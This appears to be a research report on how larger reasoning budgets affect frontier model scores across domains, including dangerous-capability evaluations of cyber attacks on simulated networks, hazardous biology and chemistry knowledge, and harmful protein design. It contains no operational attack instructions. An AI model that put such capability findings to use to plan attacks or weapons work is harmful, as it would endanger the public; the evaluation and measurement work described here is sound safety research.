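The average gain was 0.34 logits at the first step and 0.22 at the second. From high to extra-high, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.4 Pro each gained only about 0.01. Switching reasoning on matters more. Gemma 4 31B's ability rose by about one logit, from −0.85 with thinking off to 0.17 at medium.

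Averaged over models, the gains also differed between categories of problem:

| Category | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | about 0.12 | about 0.54 |
| Constraints, such as a required length or format | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Procedural problems, which involve planning or carrying out a series of steps, gained 0.37 at the first step. World knowledge's gain at the first step was between those of logical reasoning and constraints. It gained about 0.12 at the second step, so its total gain was between about 0.29 and 0.44.

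GIM places all its problems on one ability scale, so if a larger budget raised only that ability, every category would show the same gain in logits. At the first step, the gain for spatial problems was two and a half times the gain for constraints. Over the whole range from low to high, the gains were more even. Those for quantitative, logical and spatial problems were within about 0.05 logits of one another, and only those for constraints and world knowledge differed more.

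### How much of the difference could be chance

The run-to-run variation in GIM can be used to estimate roughly the chance error in these averages. The standard error is about 0.04 logits for a model's ability averaged over five runs. If each category held a seventh of the problems, the error would be about 0.10 for a model's ability in one category and 0.13 for the gain in that category. Averaging over ten models would reduce the error in the gain to about 0.04. With seven categories, the largest and smallest average gains would then differ by about 0.11 logits by chance alone.

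The actual gap was 0.25 at the first step, which is too large to be explained by chance, and 0.14 at the second, which chance could nearly explain. This estimate leaves out error from the choice of problems. All the models answered the same problems, so a few where longer reasoning helps unusually much would raise a category's average for every model, and adding more models would not reduce this error.

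Spatial problems had the largest gain at the first step but one of the smallest at the second. About 40 per cent of that drop reflects the fall in the average gain across all problems. Chance may account for some of the rest, because a medium score that is high by luck raises the first gain and lowers the second. Images may also contribute, since about 60 per cent of the spatial problems include one, and problems with images gained 0.15 logits at the second step, against 0.22 for text problems.

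### Why GIM favours a general result

Several features of GIM make gains look more general than they may be. Most importantly, its problems deliberately mix skills. A typical problem belongs to nearly three categories, but the analysis counts it only under the main one. If longer reasoning added 0.6 logits to reasoning skill and 0.1 to knowledge, and every problem depended 60 per cent on its main skill and 40 per cent on the other, reasoning problems would gain 0.40 logits and knowledge problems 0.30. Reasoning problems would then gain only a third more than knowledge problems, even though the gain in reasoning skill was six times as large. GIM's rules for writing problems also exclude obscure facts, so it has few problems of pure recall, where longer reasoning should help least.

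The calibration similarly pulls the gains in different categories towards one another. It counts each thinking level as a separate test-taker, so a problem whose scores rise steeply with the budget gets a high discrimination value. The analysis then divides the problem's rise in score by that value. Calibrating with only one thinking level per model would avoid this.

The small gain for constraints may partly be a ceiling effect, since constraints are the easiest category and a model cannot improve on a problem where it already gets full marks. Harder constraint problems often involve logic or arithmetic as well, and most of them probably count under those categories instead.

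Missing answers could also distort the results for each category. At a few of the highest thinking levels, models returned nothing usable on 8 to 13 per cent of attempts, mostly because of timeouts or cut-off responses. The analysis leaves these attempts out instead of marking them wrong. Because a model is most likely to run out of time on problems it is struggling with, this may overstate some gains at the highest levels, especially in quantitative reasoning, where the problems are hardest.

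### Mathematics, coding and biology in GIM

The people who wrote the problems also labelled them by hand, and these labels are closer to ordinary subjects than the seven categories are. The average gains from low to high were:

| Label | Problems | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 73 | 0.91 |
| Mathematics | 204 | 0.78 |
| Coding | 118 | 0.75 |
| Biology | 57 | 0.48 |
| Chemistry | 49 | 0.44 |
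| Web search | 69 | 0.38 |

These figures come from a chart in the GIM paper. Its text gives lower figures, such as 0.34 for biology, but in both, gains are roughly twice as large on problems that depend on reasoning as on those that depend on knowledge. No label with at least 30 problems showed an average loss.

Mathematics and coding gained almost the same amount, and biology gained about 40 per cent less. The smaller gain in biology could still be consistent with a common shift. Patel and colleagues also found that the strongest models differ little from one another in biology, chemistry and web search, which means that these subjects have lower loadings when models are compared. Both γ and λ are therefore lower for biology than for mathematics. If both were 40 per cent lower, the ratio γ/λ would be the same in the two subjects, and a common shift would fit perfectly.

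In GIM, a model that gains a lot in one category probably tends to gain a lot in the others too, though the evidence is indirect. The ten models' total gains have a standard deviation of about 0.27 logits. If gains in the seven categories were independent, averaging them would cancel most of the variation, so the standard deviation within each category would have to be about 0.7 logits to leave 0.27 overall. Models would then often do more than half a logit better or worse in a category than they do overall, but Patel and colleagues report that the difference is typically no more than a few tenths of a logit.

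This pattern counts against the separate-gains model, but only within GIM, where the categories share skills by design. Differences in how companies set thinking levels could also produce it. If one company's "low" already allows a lot of reasoning, its model will show small gains from low to high in every category because its reasoning budget increased less.

### Seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets

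The UK AI Security Institute's study used benchmarks that differ much more from one another. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cyber-attack tests. The five benchmarks were Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) and HealthBench (medical questions, with answers graded against doctors' criteria).

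A model could submit an answer, keep working and submit another. It made five runs at each task with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five without. When a run became very long, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary so the model could continue.

The researchers then recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. On most benchmarks, the score at one million tokens is therefore the share of runs that had submitted a correct answer by that point, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A score measured this way can never fall as token use increases, so it cannot show any harm from longer reasoning.

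McFadyen and colleagues report the gain in score between the largest budget that testers commonly use and the largest one they tried themselves. The second budget is 10 times the first on FrontierMath but 78 times the first on Humanity's Last Exam. To compare the benchmarks, we can divide each gain by the base-10 logarithm of that multiple, which gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget. For Humanity's Last Exam, this is 11.9/1.89, or 6.3 points. The last column treats the average score at the largest budget as a single probability and is only approximate.

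| Benchmark | Tasks | Budgets compared (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0.48 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | 0.41 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | 0.28 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
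| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | under 0.01 |

The differences are far larger than in GIM, but some of the figures are uncertain. Each of the 12 FrontierMath problems is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems, and it varied widely between models. Newer models may also have seen some of these problems in training, because they are public. The Terminal-Bench rate is extrapolated from a budget increase of only 37 per cent and a gain of about one task.

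The comparisons also start at very different token budgets. Most of these curves flatten as the budget grows, so gains measured from a larger starting budget are usually smaller. The SWE-Bench Pro comparison starts at 16 million tokens, so its small gain shows that little was left to gain after that point, not that reasoning contributes little to software work. HealthBench's flat curve is more surprising because it starts at only 16,000 tokens.

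The point at which accuracy levels off depends on a test's difficulty as well as its subject. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 open models on four mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond. Accuracy on the easier mathematics levelled off with much less computation than accuracy on competition problems or graduate science. Most of the comparisons are between different models, so the curves don't directly measure how much a given model gains from longer reasoning. But an easy mathematics test and a hard one could well give different values of γ, and in a study with only one of them, a difference in difficulty would look like a difference between domains.

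### More steps, more attempts or more thought

On long tasks, a tenfold increase in tokens allows less than a tenfold increase in reasoning, because McFadyen and colleagues count everything a model reads as well as everything it writes, and the model rereads its earlier work at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model writes 100,000 tokens but processes about 5 million. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the total, so ten times as many tokens would allow only about three times as many steps. The growth slows once the software starts to summarise earlier work. The usual limits for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench count only the tokens a model writes, so the study went beyond normal practice on those two tests by less than the multiples suggest.

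The study kept the amount of thinking before each step fixed, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and varied how many steps and submissions a model could make. GIM instead varied how long a model thought before giving its only answer. The flat HealthBench curve therefore shows that continuing after the first few answers adds little, but it doesn't rule out gains from thinking before the first answer.

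On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they did not, or about 8 and 4 points for each tenfold increase. On FrontierMath, the gain was about 12 points either way. Part of the difference between domains therefore depends on whether the model can get such feedback, which is realistic for a program with automatic tests but not for most expert questions.

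McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs totalling the same number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. This almost completely changed the order of the benchmarks by size of gain. The ten runs raised the success rate on HealthBench from 50 to 78 per cent and on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 per cent. Terminal-Bench gained 6 points, and FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro gained 3 each.

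The HealthBench figure is probably too high. The differences between the automatic grader's marks and those of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where full marks are 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel because the marks are too low as often as they are too high. That would be true of an average, but the best of ten noisy marks is often one that the grader set too high. Even so, the change of order is too large to ignore. Gain loadings estimated from longer runs may not apply when a user adds reasoning through extra attempts.

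### The cyber-attack curves

One of the two cyber-attack tests consists of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to find hidden text by breaking the security of a program, website or cipher. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, gaining at least one point for each tenfold increase in tokens. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were still improving at that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off at a low score, and Mythos Preview, the newest, after completing most of the attack.

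Terminal-Bench was the only one of the five other benchmarks on which every model was still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual budget. Cyber attack therefore responds to longer runs much more like other command-line work than like medical advice. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the subject matters less than whether a task lets a model use extra computation to search, use tools, revise and check its work. Capture-the-flag tasks are well suited to this, because a failed attempt usually gives the model some information and a correct flag is easy to recognise.

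Newer models also gained more from additional tokens on some tests. The rank correlation between a model's release date and the steepness of its curve was 0.94 for the capture-the-flag tasks and 0.60 for both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. It was 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro, 0.07 for Humanity's Last Exam and −0.07 for HealthBench. If newer models gain more in cyber attack, mathematics and terminal work, one shared factor might explain all three gains.

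The evidence for this is weak. Each correlation of 0.60 comes from six models, and unrelated numbers would give one at least that high about one time in 15. The curves are also in percentage points, which exaggerates gains for models near the middle of the scale.

### Comparing the gains with progress between models

Under the common-shift model, scores on a test that separates strong models from weak ones should also rise sharply with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues provide a rough way to check this by estimating how many more tasks the newest model can solve than the oldest. They counted a task only if a model solved it in at least two runs.

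| Benchmark | Gain per tenfold increase in tokens (points) | Extra tasks solved by the newest model (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.7 | 63 | 0.19 |
| Terminal-Bench | 9.2 | 25 | 0.37 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.3 | 19 | 0.33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| HealthBench | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |

If longer reasoning produced a common shift, the ratio would be the same on every benchmark. On the first four benchmarks, the gains differ by a factor of twelve but the ratios differ by a factor of only two, which is surprisingly close given how rough the figures in both columns are. Newer models are also hardly better at SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so the small gain there doesn't seem peculiar to longer reasoning.

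HealthBench doesn't fit the pattern, although the mismatch may be smaller than it looks. The 10 points refer to answers above a fixed pass mark. The average score at the largest budget was almost unrelated to release date, with a rank correlation of 0.07. HealthBench scores may change little with either newer models or longer runs.

The comparison has a more general weakness because the newest model solved its extra tasks in runs at the full budget. Those gains already include any advantage it has in using that budget, which would make the two columns agree more closely than they should. A proper estimate of λ would compare the models at the smallest budget.

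Sun and colleagues collected scores that allow a cleaner check, though with only one pair of OpenAI models, luna and sol. Raising luna from low to extra-high effort closed all of its logit gap to sol at low effort on AIME, 86 per cent on GPQA Diamond, 76 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 80 per cent on corrected SWE-Bench Pro. A perfect common shift would close the same share of the gap on every test, and these shares are nearly equal.

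### Reasoning training and reasoning budget

Much of the evidence that reasoning helps more in some subjects than in others comes from comparing reasoning models with older ones. The newer models write much more before answering, but developers also trained them to reason, usually by rewarding correct answers, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of a larger reasoning budget.

In 2024, Zayne Sprague and colleagues reported in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning such as logic. McFadyen and colleagues still cite this finding as evidence that some domains respond less to extra computation. OpenAI released o1 the same year, and later results show gains in a broader range of domains.

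About a year after o1's release, Epoch AI compared reasoning models with similar models that had no reasoning training. Only about 10 per cent of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. Scores barely changed on some tests, including creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch's explanation is that mathematics and programming are easier to train on because a computer can check the answers. It also warns that benchmarks tend to consist of easily checked tasks, which would make the improvement look more general than it is.

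For a few benchmarks, Epoch also calculated a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the older model's training compute would have to grow for it to match the reasoning model. Epoch fitted a curve relating training compute to scores in one family of models, then used it to estimate how much compute would produce the reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1. Estimates across the models and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

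This measure is relevant to the common-shift model because it expresses each gain as a difference between models, much as the ratio γ/λ does. If reasoning had the same effect as a larger training run, the factor would be equal on every benchmark. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 thinking tokens, it was four times as large on a set of practice problems for the AIME competition as on GPQA Diamond. That difference is smaller than it sounds, because ability rises with the logarithm of training computation. If the factors were 10 and 40, for instance, the gains would be in a ratio of 1 to 1.6. For the tests where scores barely changed, the factor must be close to 1, the value that means no gain.

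Claude 3.7 Sonnet can also run with extended thinking off, which helps separate the effect of reasoning training from that of a larger token budget. Epoch assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. On that assumption, the difference between the two models with thinking off is the effect of training, and the further gain from turning thinking on is the effect of budget. Training and budget contributed about equally, so if the total gain were a factor of 10, each would account for a factor of about 3.2. However, even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the effect attributed to training came from a larger budget.

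The two effects also depend on each other. Training teaches a model how to use extra tokens, so a model trained mostly on mathematics might gain mostly in mathematics. The gain loadings would then reflect the training choices of a particular period, and researchers would have to re-estimate them for later models.

Progress over time shows the same mixture of causes. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. These were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the length of software task that a model can complete half the time (as measured by the research organisation METR), and a combined index of mathematics tests. Epoch fitted several kinds of curve to earlier models and checked how well each predicted later ones. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and older models predicted best, with a jump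 between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It requires models to write working machine-learning code in at most five attempts, without outside tools. WeirdML also tests programming, so the exception is hard to explain by subject. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models and could have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, so they provide little evidence about biology or other subjects. They also cannot separate the effect of longer answers from that of reasoning training, because both became common over the same few months.

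### Which account fits best

Longer reasoning is unlikely to shift every domain by exactly the same amount. In GIM, the difference between spatial problems and constraints at the first step is too large to be chance, even though the test's design tends to even out such differences. Epoch's compute-equivalent gains also vary between benchmarks, although they include the effects of training. But the differences are small among tasks that a model can work through step by step. Mathematics and coding gained almost equally in GIM, and luna moved towards sol by a similar amount on all four benchmarks.

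A shared-gain model fits this pattern best. Its loadings would be close to those of the general factor for mathematics, coding and terminal work, and probably for cyber attack, but lower for questions that depend mainly on recall. A developer could then use the gain in mathematics as a reasonable first estimate of the gain in coding, but it would probably overstate the gain in biology recall.

The evidence against separate gains is weaker, because nearly all these results are averages over models. Average gains can be large in both mathematics and cyber attack even if the models that improve most in one are not the ones that improve most in the other. Claude Sonnet 5 may be an example, since it improved greatly on AIME but not on corrected SWE-Bench Pro. In the institute's study, only four models were tested on both FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks, too few to estimate how closely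 gains on the two are related.

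## Dangerous capabilities at larger budgets

If longer reasoning helps a lot in mathematics and coding but little in recall, it should improve cyberattack ability about as much as programming and add little to knowledge of dangerous biology. The evidence for testing this varies by capability. Testers have run the same models at many token limits on cyberattack tasks, and with thinking on and off in biology and chemistry, but the best-known results for long autonomous tasks compare successive models.

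### Cyber attack at larger token limits

The UK AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks in two ways. In short tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a single system. In cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, the model starts with some access and must complete a long chain of steps.

The AI Security Institute normally allows models 2.5 million tokens on its short tasks so that it can compare them over time. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports results without that limit. Six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt but sometimes failed the sixth. Without the limit, it solved all six every time. Success rates across all the short tasks are so high without the limit that the institute can no longer estimate how long a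 task must be before models start to fail.

On the ranges, a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack, in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The institute expects scores to keep rising beyond its 100-million-token limit, especially for recent models. That expectation fits the curves in the seven-benchmark study, which drew on a 2026 study of multi-step attacks by Folkerts and colleagues. According to McFadyen and colleagues, that study found that differences between leading models are often clearer at large budgets.

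A larger budget helps weak models much less. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open models each made ten attempts at each of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, with 15 minutes per attempt. Meta chose that limit because successful attempts usually finished well before it and extra time added almost nothing. Even counting the best of ten attempts, the models solved only 17.5 to 27.5 per cent of the tasks. The institute's stronger models, on different tasks, were still improving at 50 million tokens. The gain in cyber attack from a larger budget therefore probably depends on how capable the model already is, in which case a loading estimated from weak models would be too low for strong ones.

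It is harder to tell whether cyber attack gains more than general ability would predict. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that the newest model can solve 49 percentage points more of the capture-the-flag tasks than the oldest, about twice the gap on Terminal-Bench. Because models differ so much on these tasks, a shift in general ability alone would produce a large gain. But the study's average gains from larger budgets cover only the five other benchmarks, so we can't calculate the ratio of gain to model difference for cyber attack.

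### Why search with feedback can reward extra tokens

A simple calculation shows how a long attack can turn from nearly impossible to nearly certain as the budget grows. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and each attempt at a step has an even chance of working. The model can tell when a step has worked, and it keeps its progress. The chance of finishing depends on how many attempts the budget allows:

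| Attempts allowed in total | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 40 | less than 0.1% |
| 64 | 55% |
| 80 | 97% |

Without feedback or saved progress, the model would have to get all 32 steps right in a row, which would happen about once in four billion tries. Extra tokens help here because the model can detect when a step has succeeded and build on it.

The calculation also implies that extra tokens are useless if a step requires something the model does not know and cannot find out, because the chance of completing that step, and therefore the task, is zero at any budget. We can call a task search-bound if a model fails mainly because it runs out of budget to try and check possibilities, and knowledge-bound if it fails mainly because it lacks a fact. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low plateau on The Last Ones would make sense if the model could not do some of the steps.

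When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether their answers were right, eventual success rose significantly on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro but not on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because models can already see on the command line whether their commands worked. A model attacking a network gets much the same kind of information. However, models in the cyber tests always learned when they had succeeded, so there are no results without that feedback for comparison.

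### The institute's hardest range

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results on Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

This is a large difference between models, but not a gain from longer reasoning. The results do not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded with more tokens.

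The running times do contain some information about budget. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the institute had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded at least half the time and GPT-6 Astra at most half the time. With more time, both models succeeded in every completed run. The measured gap between two models can thus depend heavily on the budget. These estimates assume that a model would work the same way under a shorter limit, but a model that knew about the limit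 might hurry.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons not to read the result as a forecast for real companies. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start.

A single cyber score can also combine skills that improve at different rates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. Average success rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51 to 52 per cent in evasion (avoiding detection). A lack of feedback may explain part of this gap, because an attacker often gets no sign that a defender has noticed. If so, evasion would also gain less from a larger budget, but a comparison between two models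 cannot test that.

### Recall and troubleshooting in biology and chemistry

Biological danger involves at least three kinds of ability: recalling facts, troubleshooting failed laboratory procedures, and designing something new.

WMDP is a multiple-choice proxy test for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber security. In the four-dimensional extension of Epoch's index, it belongs with the science tests. ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench test troubleshooting. In ProtocolQA, a model picks the change that would fix a faulty procedure from a list, while in BioLP-Bench it has to find the error without one.

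Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes results for three models on all these tests with thinking on and off. The models also took general tests, so we can compare the gains directly. The table gives the gains in percentage points and the average gain in logits. The last column divides Qwen3-8B's logit gain by the logit gap between it and the larger Qwen3-32B when both have thinking off. If thinking produced a common shift, that ratio would be the same on every test.

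| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average (logits) | Gain divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 34.9 | 27.1 | 23.9 | 1.63 | 3.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7 | 43.4 | 30.0 | 1.60 | 2.4 |
| ProtocolQA (troubleshooting) | 23.2 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 12.7 | 14.7 | 8.1 | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 16.7 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 0.43 | 1.2 |
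| WMDP chemistry | 7.1 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| BioLP-Bench (troubleshooting) | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| WMDP biology | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.3 |

Thinking hardly changed the models' recall of hazardous biology. Their average gain on the WMDP biology questions was about a seventh of their gain on GPQA Diamond. They still got between 13 and 23 per cent of the biology questions wrong, so a ceiling effect does not explain the small gain.

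A low loading on the general factor doesn't explain the small gain on WMDP biology either. With thinking off, the gap between the two Qwen models is 0.37 logits on WMDP biology and 0.34 on GPQA Diamond, so the tests separate the models about equally well. But turning thinking on raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.51 logits on GPQA Diamond and only 0.09 on WMDP biology. This is the clearest evidence so far against a common shift. In GIM, smaller differences between models could explain the smaller gain in biology, but they can't here.

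Most of the ratios are very imprecise. The gap between the two Qwen models is four of 30 problems on AIME and less than 6 points on the 408 questions of WMDP chemistry. The ratio for WMDP biology is more reliable because that test has 1,273 questions. The gap there is 5.9 points, and the gain is 1.6 points with a standard error of at most about 1.7 points.

Scores rose more on troubleshooting than on recall, but the two troubleshooting tests gained by different amounts. ProtocolQA rose by more than GPQA Diamond, while BioLP-Bench rose less than half as much as ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA's answer options may help a model that thinks for longer, because it can check each proposed change against the procedure. On BioLP-Bench, the model must first find the faulty step, which may depend on practical knowledge. Token limits may also have inflated some gains. In the biology and chemistry tests, models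 without reasoning could write at most 4,096 tokens, while models with reasoning had no limit. Some of the improvement on ProtocolQA could therefore come from the limit cutting off answers by models without reasoning.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments, would be a better guide to dangerous troubleshooting. Meta gave part of it to four models, but at only one setting each. Two of Meta's results fit the pattern in the table. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, set to high reasoning, and Llama 4 Maverick, which has no reasoning setting, scored 86.3 and 86.4 per cent on WMDP biology. But gpt-oss-120b scored higher on the virology test (40.7 against 27.3 per cent) and on BioLP-Bench (25.0 against 15.9 per cent). Longer reasoning could be one reason, but the models differ in many other ways, including their training.

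Partial refusals can also distort such comparisons. In Meta's cyber tests, gpt-oss-120b sometimes described in general terms how to solve a task instead of solving it, which counted as a failure.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory to estimate the hazardous chemical and biological knowledge of twelve commercial models, and found that it rose within every model family over 41 months of releases. The study did not vary the reasoning budget, but its result and the WMDP scores together suggest that developers add this knowledge mainly through training. If so, a developer could measure it at a low reasoning budget without missing much, as long as the model has no tools.

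### Biological design

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to design harmful proteins and used software to estimate how often the results were both biologically plausible and hazardous. They did not make the proteins in a laboratory, so the scores are predictions rather than demonstrated harm.

Models that were better at generating biological sequences produced hazardous output more often. The rank correlation was 0.82 both before and after controlling for how often each model refused. Refusal rate was almost uncorrelated with hazardous output (−0.05) across all the models.

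The correlation of 0.82 is probably too high an estimate of how much ability determines risk. Quan and colleagues measure generation ability by how often a model produces a usable sequence, and an answer without a usable sequence cannot count as hazardous. Some of the correlation therefore follows from the definitions. An independent test of biological ability, such as predicting the properties of harmless proteins, would give a fairer comparison.

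The study also did not test models at different budgets. Each model answered each request once, and open models could write no more than 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, produced hazardous output slightly less often than DeepSeek-V3, but under that limit the comparison is weak evidence of what long reasoning would add. It is unknown whether a larger budget would improve design. The improvement could be large if a model could use prediction software to check and improve its designs, because that would turn design into a search with feedback.

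### Long autonomous tasks

Autonomous work is dangerous if a model can pursue a harmful goal for a long time without help. METR's time horizon measures autonomy by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

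The AI Security Institute calculates a similar horizon for cyber attacks, but requires 80 per cent success. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November estimate of every 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The institute also used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software at the same threshold.

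Doubling times are similar in software and cyber attack, as we would expect if one general ability drove both. But each trend compares models released at different times, so it measures how fast new models improve, not how much one model gains from a larger budget. Human working time doesn't measure a model's budget either, because a task that takes a person ten hours may take a model very few tokens or a very large number.

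A larger budget can still produce a gain that looks like months of progress. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of the tasks that take a person one hour and half of those that take four hours. Its log-odds of success fall by ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, over two doublings of task length, which is about 0.69 per doubling. If a larger budget raises the log-odds by 0.69 at every length, the model's horizon doubles. At METR's latest rate, new releases take 3.6 months to produce the same gain. Several models in GIM gained about 0.69 in log-odds between low and high thinking, though on very different problems.

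A fixed token limit also affects the trend. On the capture-the-flag tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. Newer models can therefore complete longer tasks within the institute's limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because they use tokens more efficiently. The rise in the cyber horizon reflects both this efficiency and the ability to solve harder tasks.

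Direct evidence about thinking and autonomy is mixed. Shanghai AI Lab also ran GAIA, a test of assistant tasks that need tools. Turning thinking on raised the score by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 3.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but lowered it by 7.8 for Qwen3-32B. These models date from 2025, when many models still used tools poorly, so the results may not apply to current ones. The results also cover only thinking before each step, not the extra steps that the institute's cyber ranges allow.

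### Search-bound and knowledge-bound dangers

The results so far suggest that larger budgets increase dangerous capabilities that depend on search, such as cyber attack, and leave those that depend on knowledge, such as recall of hazardous biology, almost unchanged. This pattern fits the extreme cases well, but there are exceptions in both directions. If it always held, a developer could test knowledge with a small budget and use the full budget only for search.

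Larger budgets do raise scores on some knowledge tests. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose even though models had no tools, and even when they got no feedback. WMDP chemistry scores rose 3 to 7 points, roughly in line with general science after allowing for the difference between the two Qwen models. Many chemistry questions may require a calculation or an inference, so a model can sometimes work out what it cannot recall.

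Two toxicity tests show how hard it is to tell in advance whether thinking will help with a task. In both, a model predicts whether a substance is toxic, without a long search or any feedback. One test covers proteins and the other small molecules. With thinking on, the three models gained 38, 6 and 14 points on proteins, but their scores on small molecules changed by less than 2 points. Qwen3-8B's 38-point gain may be partly an artefact, because the model scored only 47 per cent on proteins with thinking off.

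A larger budget also adds little on some search tasks. In SWE-Bench Pro, models can run programs and see the results, but scores barely rose at the largest budgets, apparently because most of the benefit comes early. Scores rose by 14 points from a model's first submission to its best, and 90 per cent of that rise came within four submissions. The gain from a larger budget therefore depends as much on where a task levels off as on whether it is search-bound.

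Tools are the most important exception for safety, because they can turn a task limited by what a model knows into one limited by how well it searches. LitQA2 questions are about findings that usually appear in only one scientific paper. Meta tested models on them with and without a tool for searching a collection that included the relevant papers. Models scored dramatically higher with the tool, and LitQA2 with the tool was the only biology test in that comparison where they beat human experts. A model that can search can use extra tokens to try another query, read another paper and compare the results.

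Meta's comparison varied access to search but not the reasoning budget, so it does not show how much a model with search would gain from longer reasoning. Testing this would require a small and a large budget, each with and without search. If the larger budget produced a much bigger gain with search than without it, the small effect of thinking on WMDP biology would be weak evidence about the risk from a model connected to the internet.

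## How many factors lie behind safety scores

Safety tests measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. If one general safety factor lay behind all of them, a developer could learn most of what these tests measure from a single refusal test. If that factor were the same as general ability, safety would change whenever ability did. The relevant studies compare different models, each at one setting, so they show how models differ but not how longer reasoning affects them.

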